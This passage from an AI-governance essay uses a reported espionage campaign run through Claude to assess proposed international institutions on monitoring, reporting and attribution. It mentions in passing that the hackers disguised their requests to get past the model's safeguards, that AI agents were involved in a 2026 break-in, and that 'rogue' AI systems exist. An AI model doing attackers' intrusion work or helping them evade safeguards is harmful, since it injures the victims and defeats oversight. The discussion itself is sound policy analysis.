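Anthropic discovered the campaign in September by monitoring how customers used Claude. An inspector in its data centres would probably have missed it, because the computers were just answering customers' requests. A test before release could have shown that Claude was able to find weaknesses in a network, but not which future users would be spies.

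Anthropic could see the campaign only because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model and run it privately, no AI company would have had accounts to monitor, and none of the proposed inspectorates would have detected the group's use of AI. The victims might have noticed the break-ins, but probably not that an AI system was doing most of the work.

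A closer precedent is the FATF, whose standards require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The IAIO's minimum standards could similarly require AI companies to look for signs of an attack and warn a national authority. The IAIO would not need its own inspectors for this. The requirement would do nothing about downloaded models, but it would oblige both Anthropic and its competitors to do the kind of monitoring that Anthropic did voluntarily.

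#### The limits of a company's response

Anthropic closed the accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It could not punish the people responsible or stop them from switching to another model. If its attribution was correct, a government was behind the attack, and only other governments could respond effectively.

Few of the designs would have given them more power to do so:

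- The IAIO certifies how states regulate civilian AI. China might have regulated its own developers well, and the United States might have regulated Anthropic well. Both could have kept their certificates while the espionage continued.
- Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement limits who can buy advanced chips. The group did not need any, because it used Anthropic's.
- MIRI's treaty doesn't forbid the use of permitted models for espionage. Even if it did, China would have a veto on the Executive Council.
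- *Superintelligence Strategy* threatens sabotage against a rival that is close to building superintelligence. That would be a wildly disproportionate response to ordinary spying.
- A warning over the US–China incident channel would have been a complaint to the suspected sponsor.

MAGIC could have prevented the campaign as it happened, since Anthropic would not have been allowed to train a model as capable as Claude. States would still have had human hackers and smaller models. A government with influence over MAGIC might also have tried to use MAGIC's systems for the same purpose.

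An institution that leaves out misuse by member states would not cover a campaign like the one in Anthropic's case. To cover it, the institution would have to examine what a government's own hackers did, and governments are least likely to accept that kind of inspection.

#### Checking the attribution

Other companies could learn from Anthropic's account how the hackers had disguised their requests. The secure channels in OpenAI's 2026 plan would have let Anthropic share more sensitive details with the operators of critical infrastructure. Bengio's laboratories might have used those details to build better defences.

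It was much harder for outsiders to check who was responsible. Anthropic published few of the technical traces that other investigators would need. It had reason to be careful, because such details can help the next attacker. But a government is unlikely to impose or accept sanctions on the word of a foreign company.

Chesterman's agency, as *International AI Institutions* describes it, comes closest to meeting this need. It would develop the forensic skills to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" AI system, and would share information about such systems. The same skills could help establish who was directing an ordinary system. The agency would still need evidence from the company and the victims, and a voting rule that kept the accused state from blocking its findings.

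The two cases also suggest different rules for reporting incidents. In 2025, the developer was the first to recognize the incident, so requiring developers to report would have worked. In 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were involved. A system that relied only on developers would have received its first report at least four days after that disclosure, so a reporting system would also need to accept reports from victims who do not yet know whether a person or an AI system attacked them.
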